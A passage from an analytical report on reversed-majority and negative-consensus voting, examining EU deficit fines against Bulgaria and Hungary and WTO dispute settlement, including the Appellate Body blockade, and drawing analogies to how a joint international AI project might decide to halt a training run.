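At the lower rate, press estimates of the fine range from about €23 million to €26 million. They may differ partly because they use GDP from different years, since the fine is a share of the previous year's GDP and Bulgaria's nominal GDP is growing quickly. Either sum is less than 1% of the overshoot for 2026.

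Bulgaria may also face questions about its statistics. According to EUalive, Simeon Djankov, who chairs the country's Fiscal Council, has said that the official deficit figure for 2025 was about €1.4 billion too low. An opposition party has taken its own claims about the accession data to prosecutors. These are allegations, but if the Commission found deliberate or seriously negligent misreporting, Bulgaria could face a second fine, this one decided by ordinary vote.

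By early December the Council had not voted on the finding. The Commission confirmed that finance ministers would also take up the Hungarian case on 11 December, according to Világgazdaság's *Dagad Magyarország költségvetési hiánya, rohanunk a megszorításokba, Kármán Andrásnak egy hete van* (2026). Belchev stressed that Bulgaria had not yet been fined.

### Whether the threat changed budgets

Defenders of the reversed vote can argue that sanctions rarely have to be imposed if the threat of them is effective. Portugal cut its deficit to 2% of GDP in 2016, the year the Commission cancelled its fine, and left the procedure in 2017. Spain left in 2019. In 2011 the EU had excessive deficit procedures open against 24 states, and by mid-2019 it had none.

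The European economy also recovered in those years and interest rates fell, which would have reduced deficits under any voting rule. In *Fiscal discipline in EMU?* (2020), Jasper de Jong and Niels Gilbert tried to isolate the procedure's effect and found that euro governments tightened their budgets more when the Council recommended more tightening. This is evidence that the procedure influences governments, but the Council issues those recommendations by ordinary vote, long before any fine.

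It is also unclear whether the reversed vote influenced Italy in its budget dispute. In late 2018 the Italian government reduced its planned deficit for 2019 from 2.4% of GDP to about 2% after the Commission objected. It made further savings in July 2019, and the Commission dropped its plan for a procedure. But the Commission was threatening to open a procedure, which needs an ordinary vote, and a reversed vote on a fine was still several steps away. Investors were also already charging Italy more to borrow.

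Hungary does not use the euro and cannot receive this fine, but its finance ministry still said that it would follow the Commission's expectations. The newspaper Világgazdaság reports that the government began rewriting its 2027 budget, starting with cuts to the courts and prosecutors, and attributes this to the risk of losing EU funds.

The funding threat also uses a reversed vote. Under the EU's rules on regional funds, a proposal to suspend new funding commitments counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within a month. Hungary's response therefore fits the view that a reversed vote can deter if the penalty is large enough. But Hungary may equally have responded because its new government wants good relations with Brussels and has EU money to collect.

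Bulgaria could lose funds too, but not quickly. Belchev told parliament that the Commission would first have to notify the European Parliament, which could ask for a dialogue on the social and economic effects. He expected this to take months, giving Bulgaria until spring 2027 to show results. His party also promised to defend wages and pensions. The reaction in Sofia so far suggests that a fine of around €25 million is mainly an embarrassment.

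### Where the discretion went

Before the reversal, the Council often softened the Commission's criticism. *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, by Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg (2016), compared the Commission's assessments of national budget plans with the versions the Council adopted. It found that the Council weakened the assessments more for powerful states and for states with Eurosceptic publics.

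Under the reversed vote, the Council has less room to do this, and more depends on what the Commission recommends. Seikel argued in 2016 that the change shifted power to the Commission, and he calls the result "flexible austerity". The Commission can enforce the budget rules strictly or give a government more time in return for economic reforms. On his account, the change made the Commission more independent without necessarily making enforcement stricter.

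The Commission has mostly been lenient. After the Council's findings against Belgium, Spain and Portugal, the Commission never recommended a fine that a government would have to pay. In *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, Martin Sacher (2021) attributes much of this restraint to a view within the Commission that fines would be inappropriate. Political judgment also affected earlier steps in the procedure. In 2016, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told a journalist that France had received extra time to reduce its deficit "because it is France".

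The Hungarian case shows how much discretion the Commission still has. In June 2026 the Commission expected Hungary's deficit to reach about 7% of GDP that year, although the Council had told Hungary to bring it below 3%. Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reports that the Commission preferred to wait until autumn because the new government hoped to unlock EU grants and planned to revise its budget path. The European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026) describes Hungary as one of nine states that had taken effective action.

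By November the forecast had risen only slightly, to 7.3%, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Brusel tlačí na Maďarsko a Bulharsko*, but the Commission now called Hungary a particularly serious case. Waiting may have been sensible because the government had only just taken office, but the forecast alone cannot explain the change from "effective action" to "no effective action". No Council vote could have forced the Commission to act sooner.

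In November the Commission also decided to take no further steps for now against the other eight states with open procedures, including France, Italy and Poland (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*). These procedures are officially "in abeyance". In 2003 the Council tried to put two procedures in abeyance against the Commission's wishes, and the Court annulled its decision. The Commission can now produce much the same result by not recommending further steps.

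This round does not look like simple favouritism towards large states. In June the Commission expected France's net expenditure to grow by 1.4% in 2026 against a limit of 1.2%, a small excess compared with Bulgaria's. The 2026 cases do not include a large state with an excess like Bulgaria's, which would be a better test of equal treatment.

Governments still have influence under the rule. According to press reports in 2016, Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, telephoned commissioners to argue against fining Spain. Each government nominates one commissioner, and the Commission decides by a simple majority of its members. A government that can't assemble a qualified majority in the Council within ten days may find it easier to persuade commissioners before they make a recommendation, and those conversations are less visible than a vote.

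The reversal may even have made the Commission more cautious. In 2003 it could recommend strict measures knowing that the Council would take responsibility. Since 2011, a recommendation to fine a euro state has been very likely to take effect, so the Commission would be blamed for any economic or political damage. If its halt recommendations almost always took effect, the technical body of a joint AI project might likewise hesitate to issue one on uncertain evidence, particularly if a halt was expensive and hard to undo.

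If this explanation is right, smaller penalties should make the Commission more willing to act. The Commission gave this same reason for cutting the fine. Bulgaria's case fits the prediction, since the Commission acted against it just as the rate was about to fall by 90%. But Bulgaria also exceeded its spending limit by an unusually wide margin, so the Commission might have acted even under the old rate.

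## How negative consensus works in WTO disputes

The WTO uses negative consensus because its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), let governments veto rulings against themselves. GATT governed most world trade from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. When one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of three or five experts heard the case and wrote a report. The report became binding only if the members adopted it by positive consensus, so the losing government could block it by objecting.

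### The loser's veto under the GATT

The United States used this veto to protect Section 337, a trade law under which imported goods accused of infringing patents faced different procedures from domestic goods. The European Community (EC), the EU's forerunner, complained that this was discrimination, and a panel agreed. In June 1989 the US blocked the panel's report for the fifth time (Raghavan 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*). The US eventually gave way, and the WTO's *Reports*, an online list of GATT rulings, shows the report as adopted. In October 1987 another panel had ruled for the EC against Canada, which had put an extra duty on European beef to offset subsidies, but GATT members never adopted that report.

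GATT panels and working groups issued 136 reports, according to the WTO's staff history *GATT disputes*. Members adopted 96 of them. The losing government blocked 28, about one in five of all reports, and most of the other unadopted reports never came up for a decision. Large traders did most of the blocking. The EC was the accused party in 19 of the 40 unadopted reports and the US in 13. Adoption became rarer in GATT's final years, and members adopted only 11 of 27 reports between 1990 and 1995.

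These figures probably understate the effect of the veto, because a government that expects the loser to block a ruling may not pursue its case. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, examined all 207 complaints they could identify from 1948 to 1989. They found that complainants withdrew or abandoned 35% of their cases in the 1980s, compared with less than 20% in the 1950s and 1970s, and they attribute the higher rate partly to stronger resistance from the accused governments.

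Complainants often obtained a remedy under GATT despite the veto. Of the 67 rulings that found a violation and whose outcome Hudec and colleagues knew, 60 were followed by at least a partial remedy. In 37 of these cases, the accused government fully removed the measure in direct response to the ruling. Adoption did not guarantee compliance, however. The study counts Section 337 among its seven failures, even though the US had stopped blocking the report. The study's data also end in 1989, just before the adoption rate fell.

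### Why governments gave up the veto

Governments agreed to reverse the voting rule during the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 negotiations that created the WTO. A large trading power could expect to both bring and face complaints in the future. The US had brought 93 GATT complaints and faced 91, so the veto hurt it about as often as it helped.

The EC had more reason to keep the veto, since it had brought 50 complaints and faced 78. Elsig and Eckhardt (2015) argue that negotiators for both powers used past and ongoing GATT cases to judge whether they would more often win or lose under new rules.

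Other governments also wanted to restrain the US, which had begun to punish trading partners without GATT approval. In 1987 and 1988 Japan, Brazil and the EC each complained about US trade retaliation, in disputes over semiconductors, pharmaceuticals and hormones in meat. Hudec and colleagues judged all three complaints valid, but the complainants dropped them. The US could reply that it had to act alone as long as the losing side could block any ruling. The Uruguay Round addressed both grievances by making the adoption of rulings quasi-automatic and including a promise by members, in Article 23 of the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, to stop deciding for themselves that another member had broken the rules.

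Losing governments gave up their veto but gained a right to appeal to a new Appellate Body, which could correct legal errors before a ruling took effect. *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2004) uses one model to explain both the surge in blocking during the 1980s and the very frequent appeals under the WTO. In the model, a government's incentive to block or appeal depends on how legally controversial the panel's ruling is. A government that would once have blocked a controversial ruling could now appeal it, but had to accept the outcome of the appeal.

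The reversal also extended a change already under way. After a ministerial meeting in Montreal in December 1988, GATT members agreed to make the creation of panels more automatic, as the WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement* (2010) explains. Until 1995, adopting a panel's report still required the loser's consent.

### The four reversed decisions

All WTO members sit in the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which makes the formal decisions in a case. The DSB still ordinarily decides by positive consensus, but the Dispute Settlement Understanding reverses this rule for four decisions that move a dispute forward.

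| Decision | When the DSB must take it, unless it agrees by consensus not to |
|---|---|
| Set up a panel, Article 6.1 | At the latest, at the second meeting with the request on its agenda |
| Adopt a panel report, Article 16.4 | Between 20 and 60 days after members receive the report, if nobody appeals |
| Adopt an appeal report, Article 17.14 | Within 30 days after members receive the report |
| Authorise retaliation, Article 22.6 | Within 30 days after the time for compliance runs out, or after arbitration if the accused government contests the amount |

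A dispute over bananas went through all four stages. From July 1993 the EC admitted a set quantity of bananas duty-free from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries but charged a duty on bananas from elsewhere. Governments had disputed the EC's banana imports several times since the GATT era (伊藤 2008). GATT panels ruled against the EC in 1993 and 1994, but members adopted neither report.

In February 1996 the United States, whose companies traded Latin American bananas, joined Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico in bringing a new complaint under the WTO. The dates below come from the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*.

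A complainant must normally spend 60 days in talks before it can request a panel. The five governments made their request on 11 April 1996. At the first DSB meeting, on 24 April, positive consensus still applied, so a single objection could delay the panel, and the DSB deferred its decision. At the next meeting, on 8 May, only a consensus against the panel could have stopped it, and the DSB set it up. The accused government cannot delay the panel for long, because the complainant can insist on a meeting within 15 days of asking for one.

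The panel found against the EC, and members received its report on 22 May 1997. The DSB must give governments 20 days to read a panel report before it meets to consider adoption, and any government that objects must explain its reasons in writing at least 10 days before that meeting. The EC appealed on the twentieth day. An appeal postpones adoption until the appeal is over, which became a serious problem in December 2019, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases.

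The Appellate Body, which was still functioning in 1997, upheld most of the panel's findings. Members received its report on 9 September, and the DSB adopted both that report and the panel's on 25 September. Article 17.14 requires the parties to accept an adopted Appellate Body report "unconditionally".

An arbitrator gave the EC until 1 January 1999 to comply. The EC introduced new rules on that date, but the US considered them just as unlawful and asked to suspend trade concessions worth $520 million. Suspending a concession means withdrawing a trade benefit, usually by raising import duties. The EC contested the amount, so the request went to arbitration. The arbitrators put the damage to the US at $191.4 million, and on 19 April 1999 the DSB authorised retaliation at that level.

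### Why one vote is enough

The winning government can save a ruling by objecting to its rejection, and nearly every case has a winner. *Why Do WTO Complaints Fail?* (2014) calculated that panels found at least one violation in about 90% of cases, which gives the complainant a reason to want the ruling adopted. In the remaining cases, the ruling clears the accused government, which then has a reason to want it adopted.

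The DSB appears never to have rejected a panel, a report or a retaliation request by negative consensus. The loser could in theory get the winner to agree to a rejection, for instance by opening another market to its goods. But two governments with such a bargain could settle the dispute themselves, and would have little need to persuade more than 160 others to join them.

A report can still go unadopted without being rejected. In December 1998 the EC asked for a panel to rule that its new banana rules must be presumed lawful until someone challenged them properly. The panel declined because Ecuador had challenged them. USTR records that the DSB never adopted this report, but mentions no decision to reject it. This was probably because nobody pressed for adoption. The EC hadn't received the answer it wanted, and Ecuador had a more useful ruling from its own parallel case. The parties can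 also agree to delay adoption. In June 2008 the DSB twice extended the 60-day limit for adopting later banana reports, each time because both sides asked for more time to negotiate.

Quasi-automatic adoption at the WTO therefore relies on a government that has something to gain from the ruling. In a joint AI project, there might be no such government when a halt is recommended. The halt could set back every member, and a government that privately favoured it would have to oppose all the others. A reverse qualified majority would make that government's position easier, because several states could protect the recommendation by abstaining.

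### The agenda block of January 1999

Dominica and Saint Lucia, which both exported bananas to the EC on favourable terms, delayed the US request to retaliate against the EC, although they couldn't defeat it. A DSB meeting begins by adopting an agenda, which requires positive consensus. On 25 January 1999, the two small states refused to accept an agenda that included the request. SUNS (1999), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that Côte d'Ivoire supported them.

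According to the WTO's minutes, Saint Lucia called the matter a constitutional issue and argued that the DSB did not yet have jurisdiction to consider the request. The objection had some basis, because two of the treaty's deadlines conflict. If governments disagree about whether a new measure complies with a ruling, a panel has 90 days to decide. But the DSB is supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days after the compliance period ends, when the panel may still be working.

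The Irish Times' *US and EU remain split over bananas* reported that the meeting could not start until Thursday, when the chairman, Kamel Morjane of Tunisia, effectively overruled the block and nobody objected. On Friday the EC asked for arbitration on the amount. *30-day 'time-out' on bananas at WTO* (Raghavan, 1999) described this as a pause for negotiation. The DSB gave the arbitration to the original panel, which was also examining the new banana rules, so the same people could settle both questions.

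The delay lasted only three days before a chairman willing to take a risk ended it. But an ordinary vote earlier in the procedure could delay the reversed vote, as with the finding that must precede an EU fine. In a joint AI project, three days could be a substantial part of the time left in a training run.

### How many disputes reach adoption

Members had filed 615 complaints by the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). By July 2023 the total was 617, and the DSB had adopted 202 panel reports in original proceedings, which exclude later disputes about compliance. That is about one report for every three complaints. Governments settle or drop many other complaints, and one report can cover several.

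The caseload has grown since then. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) links six of the 2025 complaints to the Trump administration's tariffs. The WTO numbers its disputes in sequence and had reached at least 643. By comparison, its updated database lists 317 complaints for all 48 years of the GATT.

The WTO's *Panel Reports*, an online library, listed 267 reports by January 2026. This doesn't update the figure of 202, because it counts all the reports that panels have issued, whether or not the DSB has adopted them. The DSB still adopts some reports. On 24 November 2025, it adopted one on whether Colombia had complied with an earlier ruling about frozen fries from Europe, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025).

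### A fast vote in a slow procedure

The reversed votes took up very little of the time spent on the bananas case. The table breaks down that time, from the first request for talks to the authorisation of retaliation.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the panel request | 5 February to 11 April 1996 | 66 |
| **Decision to set up the panel** | 11 April to 8 May 1996 | 27 |
| Panel proceedings | 8 May 1996 to 22 May 1997 | 379 |
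| Time until the EC appealed | 22 May to 11 June 1997 | 20 |
| Appeal | 11 June to 9 September 1997 | 90 |
| **Decision to adopt the reports** | 9 to 25 September 1997 | 16 |
| Time allowed for compliance | 25 September 1997 to 1 January 1999 | 463 |
| Dispute over the new rules and arbitration | 1 January to 9 April 1999 | 98 |
| **Decision to authorise retaliation** | 9 to 19 April 1999 | 10 |

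The complainants waited 598 days for an adopted ruling and 1,169 days for permission to retaliate. The three stages in bold, in which the DSB decided by negative consensus, took up 53 of the 1,169 days, or less than 5%. Even if the DSB had acted on the same day each time, the case would have lasted more than three years.

Some of the delay came from missed deadlines. The WTO's Understanding generally allows 12 months from setting up a panel to considering an appeal report, but the bananas case took more than 16. The arbitration on retaliation ended about five weeks late. Even when every deadline is met, the 60 days of talks, 12 months of litigation and the guideline maximum of 15 months for compliance add up to almost two and a half years.

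Disputes about compliance can add years. In November 2006 Ecuador challenged a later version of the EC's banana rules. The panel should have reported within 90 days of receiving the case but took 384. The DSB adopted the final ruling on 11 December 2008, more than two years after Ecuador's request and almost 13 years after the original complaint.

The disputed measure stays in force while the case continues. In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, the Understanding shortens the talks to 20 days, but panels are only expected to speed up as much as they can. Hudec and colleagues describe how such delays caused a problem under the GATT with "hit-and-run" restrictions. A government might limit imports of a crop at the end of a heavy harvest and lift the limit before any panel could rule. A short training run would also be over before a panel could rule.

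### What happens after adoption

An adopted ruling binds the losing government, but neither the WTO nor the winner can change that government's laws. Within 30 days the loser must tell the DSB how it intends to comply. If it can't comply at once, it gets a reasonable period of time, which the parties can agree on or an arbitrator can set. Six months after that period is set, the matter normally goes on the DSB's agenda and stays there until it is resolved. The loser must also file regular status reports.

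If the period ends without compliance, the two sides can negotiate compensation, such as lower duties on other goods, but the loser does not have to offer any. The winner's remaining option is to retaliate itself, normally by raising duties on the loser's exports, and its own importers and consumers bear part of the cost. Retaliation must match the harm from the violation, with no added penalty, and must end when the loser complies. It also comes too late to cover the compliance period. The EC kept its unlawful banana rules for 15 months after the ruling was adopted without paying anything.

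Retaliation suits large economies better than small ones. Ecuador asked for $450 million of retaliation against the EC, and arbitrators allowed $201.6 million a year. They excluded investment goods and manufacturing materials, which Ecuador's own industry needed. If retaliation against other goods and some services did not reach the total, Ecuador could suspend its protection of European copyright, industrial designs and geographical names for products.

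The US did raise its duties, and in April 2001 the EC reached agreements with the US and Ecuador to reform its banana rules. The European Commission's *WT/DS27* lists the case as solved. Retaliation may have helped to produce the agreements, since the US promised to lift its duties in return. But it did not produce a quick result. The EC proposed a reform in November 1999 and then could not reconcile the exporting countries for more than a year. Rulings in 2008 show that the solution did not last.

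Most adopted rulings don't reach this stage. According to a WTO negotiating document, the WTO had adopted 89 reports by June 2003, 77 of which found a violation. Only 13 cases had gone to a compliance panel, and arbitrators had issued seven awards on the amount of retaliation. These figures are consistent with governments usually complying, but they don't prove it, because some compliance periods were still running and some winners may have decided another case wasn't worth the effort.

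A joint AI project might avoid this gap between a binding decision and its execution if it controlled its own data centres, because its staff could stop the run as soon as the decision took effect. If a member government or a company controlled them, the other members would have to rely on it to comply, as WTO members rely on each other.

Some governments have put off compliance for decades. In 2026 the US was still filing status reports on two rulings that the DSB had adopted more than 20 years earlier (World Trade Scanner, *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*, 2026). One, adopted in July 2000, concerns Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act, which lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The other, adopted in 2001, concerns Japanese hot-rolled steel. At a meeting in June 2025, China complained that the US had left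 several adopted rulings unimplemented for years (Kanth, *Two panels established, US again blocks AB appointments*, 2025). China had an interest in complaining because some of those rulings concern US duties on Chinese exports.

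## How the WTO system was stalled despite automatic adoption

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO dispute has been able to keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer has any members to hear the case. The rule of negative consensus has not changed. The WTO's founders applied it to the adoption of appeal reports but kept ordinary consensus for appointing Appellate Body members, so a single government can block appointments.

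Appointments to the Appellate Body still need positive consensus under Article 2.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, because they are not among the four decisions taken by negative consensus. Any single government can therefore keep a seat empty. The body has seven seats and three members must hear each appeal, so a government can stop all appeals by keeping five seats empty. Members serve four-year terms, which the Dispute Settlement Body can renew once. The government only needs to withhold its consent to appointments or renewals while those terms run out.

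### How the seats emptied

The United States opposed individual judges before it opposed all appointments. According to *The Dispute Settlement Crisis in the World Trade Organization* (Payosova, Hufbauer and Schott, 2018), in 2011 the United States blocked a second term for its own nominee, Jennifer Hillman, without explaining why. It later opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had helped write. After June 2017, vacant seats went unfilled.

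| Date | Event | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's term ends | 6 |
| 1 August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's term ends | 4 |
| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing's term ends | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia's and Thomas Graham's terms end | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Zhao Hong's term ends | 0 |

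The EU shares some responsibility for the first empty seat because, according to Payosova and colleagues, it blocked a successor to Ramírez-Hernández. But in November 2017, according to Ji's *From confrontation to coexistence* (2024), 27 members proposed to start filling the vacancies and the US refused. It has refused at almost every DSB meeting since, under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that Colombia made the proposal for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, on behalf of 132 members, and that the US again refused.

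Those 132 governments are 80% of the membership, so they would win a vote that required three-quarters. The WTO's founding agreement allows votes on many matters when consensus fails. But members have voted only once, in 1995, on admitting Ecuador, and they soon decided that the vote had been a mistake. *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025) argues that regular voting would destroy the organisation, because governments could not persuade their parliaments to accept obligations imposed by other states.

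Colombia's group also argues that members have a legal duty to fill the seats. Article 17.2 of the Understanding does require the DSB to fill vacancies as they arise, but it provides no default outcome if the DSB fails to do so, and the seat stays empty.

After 10 December 2019, the Appellate Body's one remaining member could not hear new appeals alone. WTO members let the departing judges finish several appeals that had already been heard. The last report on these appeals came out on 9 June 2020, according to Stewart (2020) in *WTO Dispute Settlement*.

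### An appeal that never ends

An appeal to the empty body, often called an "appeal into the void", stops a ruling in four steps:

1. A panel sends its report to all WTO members for the DSB to adopt.
2. Before the DSB does so, the losing government gives notice that it is appealing. Under Article 16.4, the DSB then cannot consider the report for adoption until the appeal is complete.
3. Article 17.1 requires three Appellate Body members to hear the appeal. As there are none, nobody can decide the appeal or even dismiss it.
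4. The report stays unadopted. The loser has no duty to comply, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

Negative consensus would still apply if the report came up for adoption, but the report never reaches that stage. The Understanding gives the Appellate Body at most 90 days to decide an appeal but sets no consequence for missing the deadline. If it treated an appeal as rejected after 90 days, the Appellate Body's lack of members would not matter much. Because it does not, losing governments have regained something close to the veto they had under GATT.

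The US used this route in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. It told the DSB that the report "cannot be adopted today" and that it would file its arguments once the Appellate Body could hear them (WITA, *WTO Dispute Settlement Meeting*). On 30 January 2026, a panel found that some tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, which reward companies for using American-made content, violated three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The US again appealed. At the DSB meeting on 24 February, it also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

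Governments that want the Appellate Body back have also blocked rulings by appealing to it while it has no members. Once one government has used this veto, its opponents have less reason to give it up. In November 2025 the EU appealed a ruling in favour of Indonesia on stainless steel duties. The EU defended the appeal in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, pointing out that Indonesia had already appealed to the empty body in an earlier dispute over raw materials, after turning down the EU's offers of arbitration. Indonesia complained that the EU had made no such offer this time.

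The director of the WTO's legal affairs division said there had been 25 appeals into the void, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The article does not explain how he counted them, so the total is best taken as approximate.

Losing governments do not always appeal. In the two years to March 2026, the DSB adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves, according to a WTO press release, EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, therefore calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning.

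The figures leave out complaints that governments never brought. Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, report that members filed fewer complaints in 2022 than in any other year, and believe that the risk of an appeal into the void helped deter them. Members have since filed more complaints, but a government may file one just to put pressure on an opponent, even if it doubts that a ruling will ever be binding.

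### The American complaints and the replies

The main US complaint is that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority. Articles 3.2 and 19.2 of the Understanding forbid the Appellate Body to add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. In October 2026 the US presented the DSB with 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it says the Appellate Body did so.

The best-known dispute is about "zeroing", a method of calculating duties on dumped goods, which are goods that a company sells abroad for less than their normal price at home. Suppose the normal price is $100 and the company makes two export sales, one at $90 and one at $110. The first is $10 below the normal price and the second is $10 above it, so the average margin of dumping is zero. An investigator who uses zeroing counts the second sale's margin as zero instead of minus $10. This raises the average margin to $5, so the importing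 country can charge a duty.

The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in March 2001, in a case India brought against the EC, and later extended the ban to every context. The US insists it never gave up the right to use the method.

Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that negotiators often left treaty texts vague to reach a deal, and that somebody has to interpret them when a dispute arises. Under Article 17.12, the body must address every issue that the parties raise on appeal. The US also used the system heavily, initiating 55 of the 176 appeals that the body had dealt with by the end of 2017. Payosova and colleagues consider many of the US complaints legitimate, but they also blame WTO members for failing to update the rules.

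A second complaint is that the Appellate Body often missed the 90-day limit. It had a heavy caseload and part-time members, and vacancies made the delays worse after 2017. The US caused most of those vacancies, but the delays had started earlier.

A WTO ruling formally binds only the parties to the dispute, but panels rarely depart from the Appellate Body's earlier decisions on the same legal point. The United States argues that this practice lets a few judges make law for all members. Supporters of the practice reply that the Dispute Settlement Understanding aims at "security and predictability", which governments and companies would not have if similar cases were decided differently. Both arguments have merit, and the treaty doesn't specify how much weight an earlier ruling should carry.

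The US also objected to Rule 15 of the Appellate Body's working procedures, which let judges finish a case after their terms had ended. It argued that only the DSB could extend a judge's service. The International Court of Justice has a similar practice, and Payosova and colleagues find it reasonable for a judge to finish a case already under way. As a compromise, they suggested giving judges no new cases in the last 90 days of their terms.

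Other governments tried to address the complaints. The South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body Despite Concessions Offered* (2019) describes a draft decision that David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, negotiated during 2019. Among other things, the draft limited appeals to questions of law. The US vetoed it on 9 December, one day before the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals. The US thought the draft largely restated rules that the Appellate Body had already disregarded. Critics saw the veto as a sign that no procedural concession would have been enough.

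### Whether automatic adoption caused the crisis

Automatic adoption may have led to the blockade, because it removed the easiest way for a government to reject an interpretation of WTO law. According to Lamp's *Arrested norm development* (2025), the EC foresaw this problem in 1988. It admitted that letting a government veto a ruling against it made that government a judge in its own case. But it found it "equally illogical" to stop governments from blocking interpretations that might impose obligations they had never accepted.

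Governments gave up their individual vetoes over dispute rulings, but together they kept the exclusive authority to adopt binding interpretations of WTO agreements, under Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement. They could therefore overrule the Appellate Body for future cases, but they have not adopted any such interpretation in 30 years.

Lamp explains that a government could use its GATT veto without offering a better reading of the treaty. To correct a ruling under the WTO, it must start a separate procedure, propose its own interpretation and win over three-quarters of the members, or in practice all of them. Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator at the time, recalled that the US wanted the procedure to be unusable because it feared that developing countries would use it to undo the deal.

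In 2001, for example, the US, the EC and Canada all used zeroing, and all three thought the Appellate Body had misread the treaty when it ruled against the method. The EC still promised to comply and to review its other duties, and it expected other members to do the same. Canada also accepted the ruling, reportedly because its timber exporters stood to gain more than its steel producers would lose.

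The US did not want to negotiate for a right that it believed it had already secured through concessions in the Uruguay Round. In WTO talks, a government that wants a change normally offers something in return. Before the ruling, opponents of zeroing would have had to make concessions to get it banned. The ruling gave them the ban without any concessions, and the US would then have had to make concessions to remove it. A Canadian negotiator told Lamp that there was no reason to give anything up for "something we already had in our pocket".

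In 2007 and 2008 the US proposed an amendment to allow zeroing in all circumstances. The chair of the talks suggested allowing it only in some, and a large group of members rejected even that. The wider trade round then collapsed over agriculture in July 2008, and the US kept losing zeroing cases for another decade.

This history supports part of the argument. A government that can neither block nor correct a ruling has a reason to attack the body that issues it. Lamp regards the members' failure to interpret their own treaties as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the backlash. The EU and Canada lost the same veto as the US but did not respond with a blockade.

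An easier correction procedure might not have saved zeroing either, since most governments that spoke on the matter welcomed the ban. The US would probably have lost a three-quarters vote. Correction would have had a better chance on less divisive matters, such as what the Appellate Body should do when it cannot meet its deadline. Whatever caused the American anger, the US could stop the system only because appointments required consensus.

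### The interim appeal arrangement

In March 2020, sixteen WTO members, including the EU and China, agreed to set up a substitute for the Appellate Body. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) relies on Article 25 of the Understanding, under which governments in a dispute can agree to binding arbitration. Its members make that agreement before they know who will win a dispute.

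If a party wants to appeal, it asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the report goes to all WTO members. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, then hear the case and normally have 90 days to decide. Their award binds the parties without a DSB vote, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate under negative consensus. If neither side asks for arbitration, both give up their right to an ordinary appeal, and the DSB can adopt the panel's report in the usual way. The arrangement thus restores finality by avoiding the provision that suspends adoption.

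Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That total counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. Other members include the United Kingdom, China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Mexico. The US, India and Indonesia have not joined, so the arrangement cannot stop them from blocking panel reports by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body.

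Arbitrators have decided two appeals under the MPIA. In December 2022 they confirmed that Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three EU states broke WTO rules. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* argues that they gave national authorities more of the deference required by the anti-dumping treaty than the Appellate Body had, which answered one of the American complaints. Colombia was still working on compliance in February 2026. The second award, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The arbitrators reversed a central part of a panel report that had favoured China over the EU.

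The MPIA has produced only two awards in six years, but Okonjo-Iweala argues that its members' promise not to appeal into the void matters more than the number of appeals. Governments outside the MPIA can make a similar promise for a single case, as Türkiye did with the EU in a dispute over medicines. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* reports that Indonesia and the EU notified an agreement on 15 June 2026 that allows appeal arbitration if they disagree about compliance in a palm oil case.

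### Reform after the 2026 ministerial conference

In June 2022, trade ministers set a 2024 deadline for restoring a fully working dispute system. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led informal talks that produced a draft of more than 50 pages in February 2024. The draft proposed a working group in which governments could discuss the Appellate Body's interpretations. The group could recommend that members adopt a different reading, or that the DSB declare an interpretation unpersuasive. This would have made it easier to begin correcting an interpretation, but members would still have needed consensus to adopt the correction.

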